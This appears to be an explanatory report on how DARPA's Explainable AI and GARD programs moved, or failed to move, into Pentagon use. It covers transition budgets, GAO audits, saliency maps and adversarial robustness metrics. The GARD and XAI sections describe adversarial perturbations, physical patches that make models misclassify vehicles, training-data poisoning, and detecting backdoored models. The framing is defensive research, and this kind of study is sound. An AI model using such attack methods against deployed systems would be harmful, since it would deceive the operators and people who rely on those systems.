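# How US defense research on trustworthy AI reached, or failed to reach, fielded military systems

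## How Pentagon research reaches the field, and what counts as transition

Since the 2010s, the United States Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has funded research to make artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy enough for military use. Researchers on these programs have built methods for explaining a model's answers, defenses against inputs designed by an adversary to fool it, and software that keeps a self-steering vehicle within safe limits. This is assurance research. Assurance means both evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave as required and the work of producing that evidence. Capability research, by contrast, produces systems that perform military tasks themselves, such as driving a vehicle or finding targets.

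Research of either kind usually begins in organizations that do not buy or operate weapons. For a result to matter in the field, another organization has to take it over and then maintain it, use it or build it into a system. Defense officials call this "transition". They use the word for events as different as handing code to a company and putting a missile in the fleet, so statements about how much research transitions are hard to compare.

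### Who does the research and who takes it over

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the best-known AI assurance programs. The department created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to prevent and create technological surprise. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee its budget, $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, and spend it mainly through contracts. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62 percent of the research, universities 18 percent, and federal laboratories and other government bodies 11 percent. A project typically runs for three to five years, long enough to find out whether an idea is feasible, and program managers stay for about as long. Roughly a quarter of them leave each year, so the person who commissioned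 a tool may be gone before anyone outside the program has tried it.

The Army, Navy and Air Force also run laboratories, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory. Their staff generally work closer to their service's current needs and to the offices that buy its equipment. Prime contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, hold the main contract for a weapon system and are responsible for making its parts work together. Their engineers usually have to accept a new method for checking flight software before it can affect an aircraft.

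The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) opened in 2018 to spread the use of AI through the Department of Defense. In 2022 the department merged it and several other offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which it has reorganized since. Under the department's February 2022 *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering had the lead on AI policy for basic research. DARPA's director reports to that under secretary, while the head of CDAO at first reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. A DARPA tool that moved to CDAO thus passed from one chain of command to another.

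### The budget stages and the valley of death

Congress funds defense research in numbered categories called budget activities. The first three, 6.1 to 6.3, make up the "science and technology" budget. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Activities* describes basic research (6.1) as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) directs the resulting knowledge toward a military need, and advanced technology development (6.3) produces working demonstrations. Nearly all of DARPA's money goes to these three activities, which made up 15, 39 and 44 percent of its budget in fiscal 2021. Activities 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 apply existing knowledge to current or near-term operational needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In its fiscal 2021 request, the department added 6.8 for software pilot programs.

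| Stage | Source of money | Who usually pays | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research | 6.1 and 6.2 | DARPA, service research offices and laboratories | Papers, algorithms, experiments |
| Advanced technology development | 6.3 | DARPA, service laboratories | Demonstrations, early software |
| Component development and prototypes | 6.4 | The services, with some central prototyping funds | A prototype for realistic trials |
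| System development and demonstration | 6.5 | A service's program office | A complete system, ready for formal testing |
| Procurement | Procurement accounts | The program office | Production units |
| Sustainment | Mostly operation and maintenance accounts; 6.7 for upgrades | The service that operates the system | Repairs, software updates, training |

A program of record normally funds the later stages. This is an acquisition program with its own approved line in the defense budget, which gives it money to buy and sustain a system. Some DARPA projects get that far. The trade outlet Defense Media Network cites the anti-ship missile LRASM and the uncrewed ship ACTUV, which both won approval for follow-on government funding.

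Many others stop at the gap between 6.3 and the next two activities, 6.4 and 6.5, known in the field as the "valley of death". The payer changes at that point. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2021 that DARPA did not fund 6.4 or 6.5 work, the engineering and demonstration that might win over a reluctant service. The service has seldom set money aside for an invention it did not ask for. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that buyers may want a more mature technology than the research side is willing to pay for.

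There is money for technology that has left the research stage, but the services plan how to spend it long in advance. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), the department's request for fiscal 2026 included more than $20 billion for science and technology and more than $40 billion for advanced components and prototypes. An organization first proposes a project in its program objective memorandum, which sets out what it wants to fund. Senior officials review the proposal, it becomes part of the President's budget, and Congress appropriates the money. This process can take almost two years. If a service decides to adopt a DARPA tool on the day the research contract ends, the developers could go nearly two years without funding for the work unless somebody diverts money from another project, and a university team may break up in that time.

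Congress has tried to close part of the gap with a program called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies. Since fiscal 2022, it has given small or nontraditional defense companies procurement money while they wait for funding through the regular budget. For example, it has helped small firms deliver more mine-detection sensors for uncrewed vessels. But the money is for products that have completed development and companies with no more than $500 million in defense contracts, so a university group with an unfinished test tool meets neither condition.

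### Four levels of outcome

A research result can reach four levels. It is *released* when its makers have published it for anyone to take. It is *maintained* when a paid owner in the department is responsible for its upkeep. It is *used* when a program relies on it for a real decision, and *fielded* when it is part of an operational system or of that system's required process.

A hypothetical program can go through all four stages. A university group on a DARPA contract writes a program that gradually alters aerial photographs to find the point at which a drone's recognition software starts to mistake trucks for buses. The program is released when the group posts the code on a public website. It is maintained once an Air Force laboratory assigns two salaried engineers to fix its faults and keep it running as other software changes. It is used when the office buying a new reconnaissance drone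 runs it on two competing recognition models and rejects one because of the results. It is fielded when the Air Force later requires every software update for the drone to pass the test before a squadron may install it, even though the program never runs on the drone itself. Much assurance work could reach the field only as a step in a required process.

Tools usually reach these levels in order, but a program office can download code that nobody maintains and still base a decision on it. The evidence also differs by level. Anyone can check a public code repository. Budget documents or a named responsible office can show that a tool is maintained. The best evidence of use is a program official's account of a decision, and the best evidence of fielding is a written requirement or a technical description of the system in service. Military programs often keep such documents from the public,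 so a tool may have reached the upper two levels even if there is no public evidence of it.

Press statements rarely make these distinctions. An agency can accurately announce that it has "transitioned" a tool to another office even if that office has only received a copy and put nobody in charge of it. "Transitioned to the open-source community" may mean only that the agency released the tool. Readers can't learn from either statement what the recipients did with it.

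The official definition of transition has also widened. GAO reported in 2026 that officials had generally counted a transition only when a technology entered an acquisition program. In August 2022, three under secretaries of defense signed a memorandum that also recognized fielding a new capability, transferring a technology into use in industry, and transferring it to another government agency. The wider definition fairly reflects how DARPA's results reach users. It also means that a tool with only civilian users can count as a transition, just as a new air defense system can.

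### Attempts to count transitions

DARPA's record looks strong if one counts successes. The Potomac Institute's 2001 study, *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, credited the agency with more than 120 products or technologies in fielded systems over forty years, about three a year, and about five a year in the final decade. Calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many projects attempted transition and what happened to the rest, and GAO had complained about DARPA's records on that point as early as 1974.

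For its fullest attempt to find a transition rate, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO looked at the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It concluded that DARPA had had some success with transition, but had defined and assessed outcomes too inconsistently for anyone to report a reliable rate for the whole portfolio. For example, Nextgov reported that DARPA had counted a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls as a transition because it had gone on to follow-on development, while GAO classed it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended. The department had no standard definition of transition at the time, so DARPA could choose its own.

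The auditors then drew a random sample of 10 programs and studied them closely. Four factors contributed to success:

- military or commercial demand for the planned technology;
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest;
- active collaboration with the organizations that might take the technology over;
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

Of the four factors, GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important, and both were generally evident when a program began. Collaboration and technical results became evident only once work was under way. If that pattern holds, a program's prospects depend a good deal on choices DARPA makes before researchers have produced anything. But ten cases is a small sample, and without reliable outcomes for the other 140 programs, nobody can say how often programs with all four factors still fail.

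GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, left it largely to program managers, and gave them little training in it. GAO made three recommendations and later closed all three as not implemented. The first was that DARPA's leaders assess each program's transition strategy at the milestone reviews where they already judged its technical progress. The Defense Department replied that the director already took part in transition discussions throughout a program's life and that a dedicated office helped managers with their plans. The second recommendation was more training for program managers. The department preferred DARPA's existing practice of tailoring instruction to each program, because managers stay only briefly. The third was that DARPA publish more technical data from completed programs through its Open Catalog and other government repositories. The department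 rejected this outright because it did not want to make the use of such repositories mandatory.

The department's objections have some merit. Stephen Welby, a senior research official, wrote in response to the audit that transition was a key focus for DARPA and that several findings misdescribed its processes. An agency that exists to test improbable ideas should also expect many of them to fail. But the rate is still missing. The refusal to require publication matters especially for assurance research, because a public release is the easiest of the four levels to reach and the only one outsiders can readily verify.

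Officials elsewhere in the department do report transition rates, and the rates are high. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (March 2013) reviewed 20 programs that exist to move technology to military users and found an average reported rate of over 70 percent. About a quarter of the projects that transitioned had gone to other organizations, such as test centers, for further development, and most programs did not track projects after the handover. The department declined to require such tracking because, it said, following hundreds of projects would take too much labor.

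More recently, three prototyping programs under the research and engineering office reported that 42 of 50 projects (84 percent) transitioned in fiscal 2023 and 11 of 14 (79 percent) in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. These rates are a poor guide to DARPA's because prototyping starts closer to fielding. In the largest of the three programs, the military departments also typically pay at least half of a project's cost, so a future owner has committed money from the start. The office's definitions also don't cover a prototype that informs a service program without joining it. The office counts a transition when a prototype goes to a service's program of record, and records "no transition" when a prototype fails technically or fails to "inform" a service program.

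The count of transitions may improve. In February 2024 the research and engineering office set up a group to track transitions throughout a technology's life, and that work was continuing in August 2025. One official estimated that the office's data collection captured only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects.

### The research office's weak hold on service budgets

Better tracking alone would not redirect any funding. The research and engineering office supervises defense research across the department, including DARPA's, but it has no legal authority to certify the services' research budgets. That authority would let it receive each proposed budget early, judge whether it was adequate, and trigger a report to Congress if it was not. Officials told GAO that they currently see only top-line figures and generally have less than two weeks to review them. When a service declines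 to fund something, they must rely on "the power of persuasion".

The officials described several cases in which field commanders wanted a technology that was ready but no service had budgeted for it. One was the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of targets so that they can plan strikes across the services. It was unclear which service would lead the project, and the research office had to run the prototyping itself. By the time of GAO's report, the network was moving to an Air Force program of record. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a central fund for joint experiments, offered funding but met resistance from the services. Army officials first thought its grants were "free money", then learned that the department would cut their other research funds to match. Navy officials complained that the office had picked projects outside the Navy's priorities.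 The department proposed canceling the fund in its fiscal 2026 budget.

GAO recommended that Congress consider granting certification authority over research budgets. The Army, Navy and Air Force objected, citing delay, extra work and a loss of autonomy. Congress has already given such authority to a few other offices, including the Test Resource Management Center, which reviews the services' budgets for test and evaluation, the formal process for checking that systems work and are safe. Even this authority would be an imprecise way to get a research tool into use, because a reviewer can call a budget inadequate, but the service still decides which office will own the tool and who will run it.

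### The routes out of DARPA

*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) is the transcript of a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interview with Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which runs much of the agency's AI research. Turek described DARPA's investments as falling between two goals, building up a research community that the military will need and getting a new capability to troops as fast as possible. A program closer to the first goal can meet its aims even if no weapon program ever uses its software.

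Turek called CDAO a natural partner because a tool that reaches it can spread across the entire department. His example was GARD, a DARPA program on defending AI against deliberate deception, which had provided tools to CDAO. GARD had also released tools as open source, so that developers anywhere could strengthen their own systems while CDAO adapted the same software to military needs.

He thought that commercial firms were sometimes the most efficient way into the department. A company that also sells to civilian customers can support its product from its revenue, so the military doesn't have to find money to sustain it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, can then pick the best product on the market. The company maintains the tool instead of the government, but only as long as it finds the product worth selling. This approach suits tools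 with a broad civilian market better than software that tests how a missile recognizes its target, which has few buyers outside the military.

Turek's early example is Media Forensics, a DARPA program that ran from 2016 to 2020. Its researchers wrote algorithms that gave an image or video a numerical integrity score, so that an organization could automatically filter large volumes of material or decide what to examine first. Turek said DARPA passed algorithms to JAIC "for assessment" and to demonstrate them across the force. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had worked at JAIC, described it as a customer of the program. That suggests real demand, a factor GAO had ranked among the most important. But an office that is assessing a tool does not yet depend on it, and neither man mentioned a budget for keeping the algorithms current or a decision that rested on their scores. They also did not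 say whether JAIC maintained the algorithms it received or whether any program used them. Turek did say that DARPA was publishing some algorithms from this line of work, through a successor program called Semantic Forensics, as starting points for commercial products.

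## The Explainable AI program and its saliency toolkit

Turek also managed the second half of DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. By then deep learning had made computers much better at tasks such as recognizing objects in images. But a deep learning model reaches its answers through millions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons. DARPA wanted intelligence analysts and drone operators to understand why a model gave a particular answer, so they could judge when to rely on it. The part of the program that the Pentagon later paid to maintain is a software library with a narrower use, which is to show engineers which parts of an image affect a model's answer.

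### What DARPA set out to deliver

David Gunning created the program and ran it until 2019. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told prospective contractors to design for two kinds of user. One was an analyst searching large amounts of video, images and text, who had to decide which of a model's recommendations to pursue and which were false alarms. The other was an operator directing a drone in simulated missions. After each mission, the drone's software would explain its behavior, and the operator would decide which tasks to give the drone next.

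The first part of the work was to build explainable models and interfaces to present the explanations. Gunning suggested three approaches. A team could alter a deep learning model so that it learned features a person would recognize. It could choose a more structured kind of model that people could follow. Or it could treat the original model as a black box and use its behavior to infer a simpler model that roughly matched it. He expected to fund 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA selected 11, according to the program's own retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

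A twelfth team worked on the psychology of explanation. It was to summarize what psychologists knew about how people explain things to one another, then write a computational model to predict whether a given explanation would work. The Naval Research Laboratory handled the third part, evaluation. Under Gunning's plan, it would measure whether users found an explanation clear and useful, whether they could predict what the system would do, whether they did their own task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Teams could earn extra credit if users could also correct the system's errors.

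The promised final product was a toolkit, which DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* described as a library of machine learning and interface modules that developers could use to build future explainable systems. Once the program ended, the toolkits would be "available for further refinement and transition into defense or commercial applications". Neither this description nor Gunning's plan named a service or program office that had agreed to take them. XAI started with a plausible military need, but without a named customer it lacked firm evidence of the demand that GAO had linked to successful transition.

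The program did not carry out two parts of its plan. The psychology team wrote useful descriptions of how explanation works, but Gunning and colleagues conceded that a computational model was "a bridge too far". DARPA had also intended all the teams to work on common test problems in the second phase, but it let them work on a range of problems instead because the managers thought they would learn more that way. That was a reasonable choice for a research agency, but it left engineers in weapons programs with no head-to-head results to help them choose the best method for a particular job.

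### What the user studies found

The program's researchers tested explanations on people at an unusual scale. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that this step is commonly skipped. XAI teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants, according to Gunning and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, worked alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These totals do not show how many participants were analysts or service members.

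The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators also wrote a system for scoring each study's task, choice of users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. The retrospective covers how to design such studies more fully than how large the benefits were. Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the program's general findings, also without effect sizes.

The clearest example of improved understanding came from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. Their software explained a model's diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing the radiologist other X-rays, chosen as most likely to teach a person how the model decided. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the model's answer better than the condition itself. They had therefore learned something about the model, perhaps including where it went wrong, but the result does not show that they diagnosed patients better.

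Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that only gave decisions. But this preference does not establish appropriate trust, which was the program's goal, because a persuasive explanation could lead an operator to accept a wrong answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that users trusted self-driving software much more when they could also give it advice, such as a written rule to follow at certain junctions. The advice also made the car safer, which makes the added trust easier to defend.

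Evidence that explanations helped people perform a task was more conditional. In Turek's summary, an explanation helped only if the task was hard enough for the user to need it. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. When researchers compared four combinations of heat maps and explanations of the rewards an AI agent expected, each had strengths but none was clearly best. The researchers later realized that participants were getting tired just from figuring out how to assess the agent.

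The most promising task result concerned poisoned models, which an attacker has secretly trained to fail when a certain pattern appears. Carnegie Mellon University researchers built a tool that let a person probe a model for such patterns. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors then available. This was a real testing task that a defense laboratory might need to do. However, Turek reported a comparison with automated systems, not with a person who lacked the tool, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the explanations and how much from human judgment.

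Experiments outside the program weaken the case that explanations improve decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* asked people to choose between two answers with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports a test with professional fraud analysts and real online transactions. Three popular explanation methods did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing the model's prediction alone. Neither experiment involved a military task, and both are consistent with Turek's finding that explanations help only under certain conditions. But a program office would have needed to find out whether its task met those conditions before paying to put explanations on an operator's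 screen.

Explanation methods could also be useful without a human reader. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom used explanations to improve accuracy, although Gunning had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. It compared the parts of an image behind a model's first answer with the evidence the model had used for that class in training, and could change the answer if they did not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on images of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs, and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These small gains showed that explanation techniques could help engineers check and improve a model before anyone used it.

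### From many prototypes to one library

By 2021 the teams had produced a varied collection of papers, data and prototype software. Kitware, a computer vision company in New York State that had joined the program in 2017, took on assembling a toolkit from it. According to Kitware (2023), this one-year follow-on effort produced the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK. The toolkit consists of a searchable repository of independent contributions and a common software framework, according to its website.

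The repository and the common framework needed very different amounts of upkeep. A repository can list a university team's code even if the student who wrote it has left and it no longer runs. But someone has to test and repair a common framework to keep it working as the software around it changes. Kitware concentrated its framework on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to mark the areas that influenced a model's answer. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023) presented the resulting library in *Xaitk-Saliency*. The Air Force and DARPA had supported their work.

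Gunning had written of analysts and operators as the intended users, but Hu and colleagues named data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners as their main users. They hoped the maps would help these users decide whether a model was fit to deploy. They chose "black-box" methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the library could work with models built in any of the common software frameworks. These methods also suit a government tester who receives a contractor's model without access to its inner workings.

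The library reflects some of the program's interest in autonomy. It includes a method for systems that learn a series of actions by trial and error, the kind of learning Gunning had wanted for drones. Hu and colleagues demonstrated it with an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout.

### How black-box saliency works

The basic idea is to hide parts of an image and see how the model's answer changes. One of the library's methods, RISE, does this with random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published it in 2018, and Petsiuk and Saenko also worked on Guided Zoom. The procedure has four steps:

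1. Divide the image into a coarse grid and hide a random selection of the cells. The pattern of visible and hidden cells is a mask.
2. Give the masked image to the model and record its score for the answer under examination, such as "aircraft".
3. Repeat this with many different masks.
4. Add up the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score, and divide by the number of times a pixel would be visible on average.

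In symbols, the saliency S of a pixel x is:

S(x) = (1 / Np) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(x)

Here, I is the image and Mᵢ is the i-th mask, which is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden. I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, and f is the model's score for it. N is the number of masks, and p is the probability that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. S(x) therefore estimates the model's average score when pixel x is visible. RISE softens the edges of its masks, so some values fall between 0 and 1.

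Suppose an engineer wants to know how a model detects aircraft in overhead photographs. The test image has four regions: an aircraft, its shadow, a runway and some grass. There are six ways to leave exactly two regions visible, so N is 6, p is one half and Np is 3. The model gives these scores for "aircraft":

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and shadow | 0.9 |
| Aircraft and runway | 0.3 |
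| Aircraft and grass | 0.3 |
| Shadow and runway | 0.7 |
| Shadow and grass | 0.7 |
| Runway and grass | 0.1 |

The shadow is visible in three masks, so its saliency is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.77. The aircraft gets (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.50. The runway and the grass each get (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.37. The model relies more on the shadow than on the aircraft, and it may well miss aircraft on a cloudy day. Some masks show the runway beside the shadow or the aircraft, which raises its score even if the runway itself doesn't matter, so the engineer has to compare regions rather than read each score on its own.

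A real saliency map needs many more masks. The sample code from Hu and colleagues uses 500 to explain the objects a model has found in one image. Each mask is based on an eight-by-eight grid, and each cell is as likely to be visible as hidden. The model has to run once for each mask. A laboratory can leave it running overnight, but an operator waiting for an answer may not have time.

### What a saliency map can show a tester

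The shadow problem is adapted from a hypothetical case by Hu and colleagues. In their version, two models have similar accuracy on test images that resemble the training images, but one has learned to look for shadows. Saliency maps might reveal this difference, which the accuracy figures alone would not, and the engineer could then choose the other model or collect photographs without shadows.

Their actual experiment was less conclusive. They compared two models on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 drone images with more than 540,000 labeled objects. The models scored 30.8 and 25.9 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100. The maps suggested that the first model recognized pedestrians mostly by their heads and feet, and the second mostly by their torsos. A tester could now check how each model performs when a wall hides people's legs.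 But Hu and colleagues did not show that the maps predicted which model would fail in new conditions, and they left open whether any measure of a map's quality could do so.

The method itself has several limits. A map shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their features the model uses. If it highlights an aircraft's tail, the model may be responding to the tail's shape or to a painted marking that only some aircraft carry. If either of two features is enough for the model to recognize an object, hiding one may barely change the score, and the map will understate the importance of both. An image with gray patches over it is also unlike anything in most training sets, so the patches themselves may cause part of a change in score. Each map covers only one image, so a tester who looks only at a few striking examples may miss the conditions in which the model fails.

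Hu and colleagues warned that saliency maps can mislead and may not faithfully reflect the model. They cited a 2018 experiment in which Julius Adebayo and co-workers replaced a trained model's learned numbers with random ones. With some methods, the maps looked much the same afterward, even though the change had erased what the model had learned. Those methods use a model's internal calculations, while RISE uses masks, so the result is not direct evidence against RISE. It does show that people can't judge whether a map is faithful by whether it looks sensible. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes current explanation techniques in general as tending to be "untrustworthy".

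Testers can check a saliency map to some extent. In one common test, software deletes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. In another, it starts with a blank image and adds those pixels back. Hu and colleagues reported such checks, and a comparison with random maps, for a tool that highlights differences between two people who look alike on surveillance video. Later XAITK release notes list a first built-in metric, entropy. It measures how widely a map's highlights are spread, so it can identify compact maps, which are easier to read, but it can't show whether they are correct.

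Saliency maps are therefore most useful to a tester for raising suspicions that an ordinary test can confirm. In the shadow example, the engineer would remove the shadows from a large set of images and measure how many aircraft the model then missed. That number would be much stronger evidence for a deployment decision than the map.

### CDAO's money and the code since 2024

Kitware had started looking for a customer in the department before CDAO existed. While the JAIC was still open, Kitware wrote that the saliency library was a centerpiece of their talks about adding explanations to the center's testing process. In December 2023 the company announced a $1.7 million Defense Department contract for AI testing software. Kitware cited its work on XAITK as a qualification, but the main product was to be software that simulates how changes in a camera's settings affect an image. The contract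 was probably the first phase of Kitware's work for JATIC, CDAO's suite of tools for testing AI models, although Kitware did not name the suite in the announcement.

In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced the next award, a $2.2 million contract for a second phase of JATIC, to continue work on XAITK and on the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which tests models on altered images. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) gave the term as one year. The company did not say how it would split the money between the two toolkits. By comparison, 11 XAI teams at the rates Gunning expected would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year.

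This award meets the definition of *maintained*. CDAO was paying Kitware, which said it would "continue to develop and maintain" both toolkits. XAITK's public page for the project lists Kitware staff as maintainers and a program representative from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Kitware's developers overhauled the code to meet JATIC's requirements and added another variant of RISE. The company also said the new phase would help CDAO move the tools into "more operational environments" and increase their adoption across the department. These were goals, and Kitware did not name a program that had relied on a saliency map to accept or reject a model.

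Somebody was still publishing the software after the award's stated one-year term, which ended around November 2025 if it began when Kitware announced the contract. Anaconda's *xaitk-jatic* page, which covers the package that adapts the library to JATIC, shows an update in January 2026 and 67,300 downloads in total. In February 2026, the *xaitk-saliency* page on DepScope, an index of software packages, listed version 0.14.2 of the main library with 377 downloads a week. These records do not show who was paying for the work. Download counts are weak evidence of use, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

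In December 2025, Kitware announced a $3.7 million DARPA contract to build a different toolkit, for evaluating generative AI (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). It still offers XAITK to defense customers as well, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*. In November 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). That statement covers the office's programs in general, so it is unclear whether the saliency library still has a budget.

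### What outlasted the program

XAI's results reached different levels, and only the saliency library has clear public evidence of a paid owner in the department.

| Result | Highest level shown publicly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency library | Maintained, under the one-year award from 2024 | A current source of money, and a program decision that relied on it |
| Other software in the XAITK repository | Released | A paid owner |
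| Explanations for analysts and operators | Released, as research and prototype code | A military system that adopted them |
| Explainable policies for autonomous vehicles | Released, as research and a general method in the library | A vehicle program that adopted them |
| Descriptive models of explanation | Released | A test procedure that requires them |
| Computational model of explanation | None | A working model |

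The library was more practical than the other results because an engineer can run it on a finished model without changing the system around it. An explanation for a drone operator has to appear on screen in time to be useful, and the program office has to pay for the interface, the training and another round of tests. That purchase would have been hard to justify when the evidence that explanations improve decisions was mixed. The public record does not show whether any office considered such a purchase.

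The psychologists' work may have spread in a way that is harder to trace, because a military test team could follow their advice without installing any software or telling them. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the publications he wrote with other members of the psychology team, including a 2021 report to DARPA on how to test people and AI systems working together. At a command and control conference in 2022, members of the team presented ten recommendations for developing and assessing AI. The following year they published advice on "minimum necessary rigor" in tests of people working with AI.

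## The adversarial robustness program GARD and its test software

Saliency maps help engineers find mistakes that a model makes on its own, such as relying on an aircraft's shadow. An adversary can also cause mistakes by changing what the model's sensors pick up. DARPA started another assurance program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to find defenses against such attacks. It planned GARD to last four years and requested no money for it after fiscal 2024. CDAO then helped to develop parts of GARD further, mainly parts of its software for measuring how vulnerable a model is.

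### How an attacker deceives a model

An image recognition model turns the brightness of thousands of pixels into a score for each possible answer. Training teaches it to score the right answer highest on its training images, but doesn't ensure that the scores stay steady when many pixels change slightly at once. An attacker who finds a harmful combination of these changes can make the model give a wrong answer for an image that looks normal to a person. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, GARD's manager Bruce Draper recalled a famous case in which faint noise made a model mistake a panda for a gibbon.

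Other attacks take place in the physical world. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Turek described a printed sticker, or "patch", that makes a model overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. An attacker who can reach the training data may also poison it, so that the model learns something false before deployment.

Researchers commonly measure robustness by the worst result an attacker can achieve with a change of limited size. For an image x whose correct answer is y, this is:

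worst-case loss = max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, δ is the change to the image, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For example, the limit ε might let each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The model is robust on that image only if its answer stays correct under the most damaging change within the limit.

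In adversarial training, the best-known defense, software searches for damaging changes to the training images at each step and adjusts the model to answer correctly despite them. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for proposals, described the method as powerful because it works against any attack that stays within the limit. But it was slow, and it protected a model only against the kind of change used in training. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so training with a small limit on every pixel doesn't cover it.

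Suppose an engineer tests a model that recognizes military vehicles, first on ordinary images and then on attacked ones:

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images, no defense | 90% |
| Attacked images, no defense | 10% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 45% |
| Attacked images, new defense | 70% |

The attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy by 80 percentage points, from 90 to 10 percent. One of GARD's two main measures was the share of this loss that a defense recovers. Here the new defense raises accuracy under attack to 70 percent, so the share is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.75. The other measure was the new defense's gain divided by the gain from a standard defense such as adversarial training. The new defense gains 60 points and adversarial training gains 35, so the ratio is 60 / 35, or 1.71.

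A program office would also need to know the defended model's accuracy on ordinary images, which neither ratio includes. If that accuracy were 84 percent, the defended model would get six fewer images right in every hundred than the undefended model, even without an attack. Draper said there was always some trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The results also depend on the attack. Another tester might design an attack to get around the new defense, reducing the defended model's accuracy to 25 percent. If the undefended model still scored 10 percent, the share recovered would fall from 0.75 to 0.19. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack than those tested may cause more damage.

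### What GARD promised

DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defenses based on that theory, and a way to compare the defenses. It excluded research aimed only at stopping particular attacks. The defenses had to work against varied classes of attack. An attacker might know everything about a model, be able only to send it inputs and see its answers, or have no direct access. The attack might come during training or afterward, and it might alter a digital file or a physical object. Every defense team had to work on still images and on either sound or video.

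DARPA set ambitious targets. Defenses for images had to recover more than 30 percent of the accuracy lost to attacks in the first phase, 70 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third. They also had to beat the standard defense by factors of 1.3, 2 and 3. For sound and video, the third-phase factor was 100. Since a defense can't normally recover more than all of the lost accuracy, a team could meet that target only if the standard defense was almost useless, recovering less than 1 percent.

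DARPA required at least one physical-world test in each phase of GARD, but it treated the program as basic research and put military systems and military datasets out of scope. A military service that wanted to use a GARD defense would therefore have had to find out for itself whether the defense worked on its own data, such as infrared images of vehicles.

The teams also had to use attacks that researchers had already published, although the testbed's developers would add new ones as they appeared and adapt them to the test scenarios. Everyone could then compare defenses against the same attacks, but the test was easier than what a defense might face from an enemy, who can study the defense and design an attack for it.

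### How the defenses held up

GARD's managers openly acknowledged this weakness. DARPA (2021) said in a news release that researchers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that even minor variations got past it. By 2023, Draper did not expect anyone to find one defense that would be "perfect forever". He told the Open Source Initiative that he expected attackers to keep getting around defenses and researchers to keep responding with better ones.

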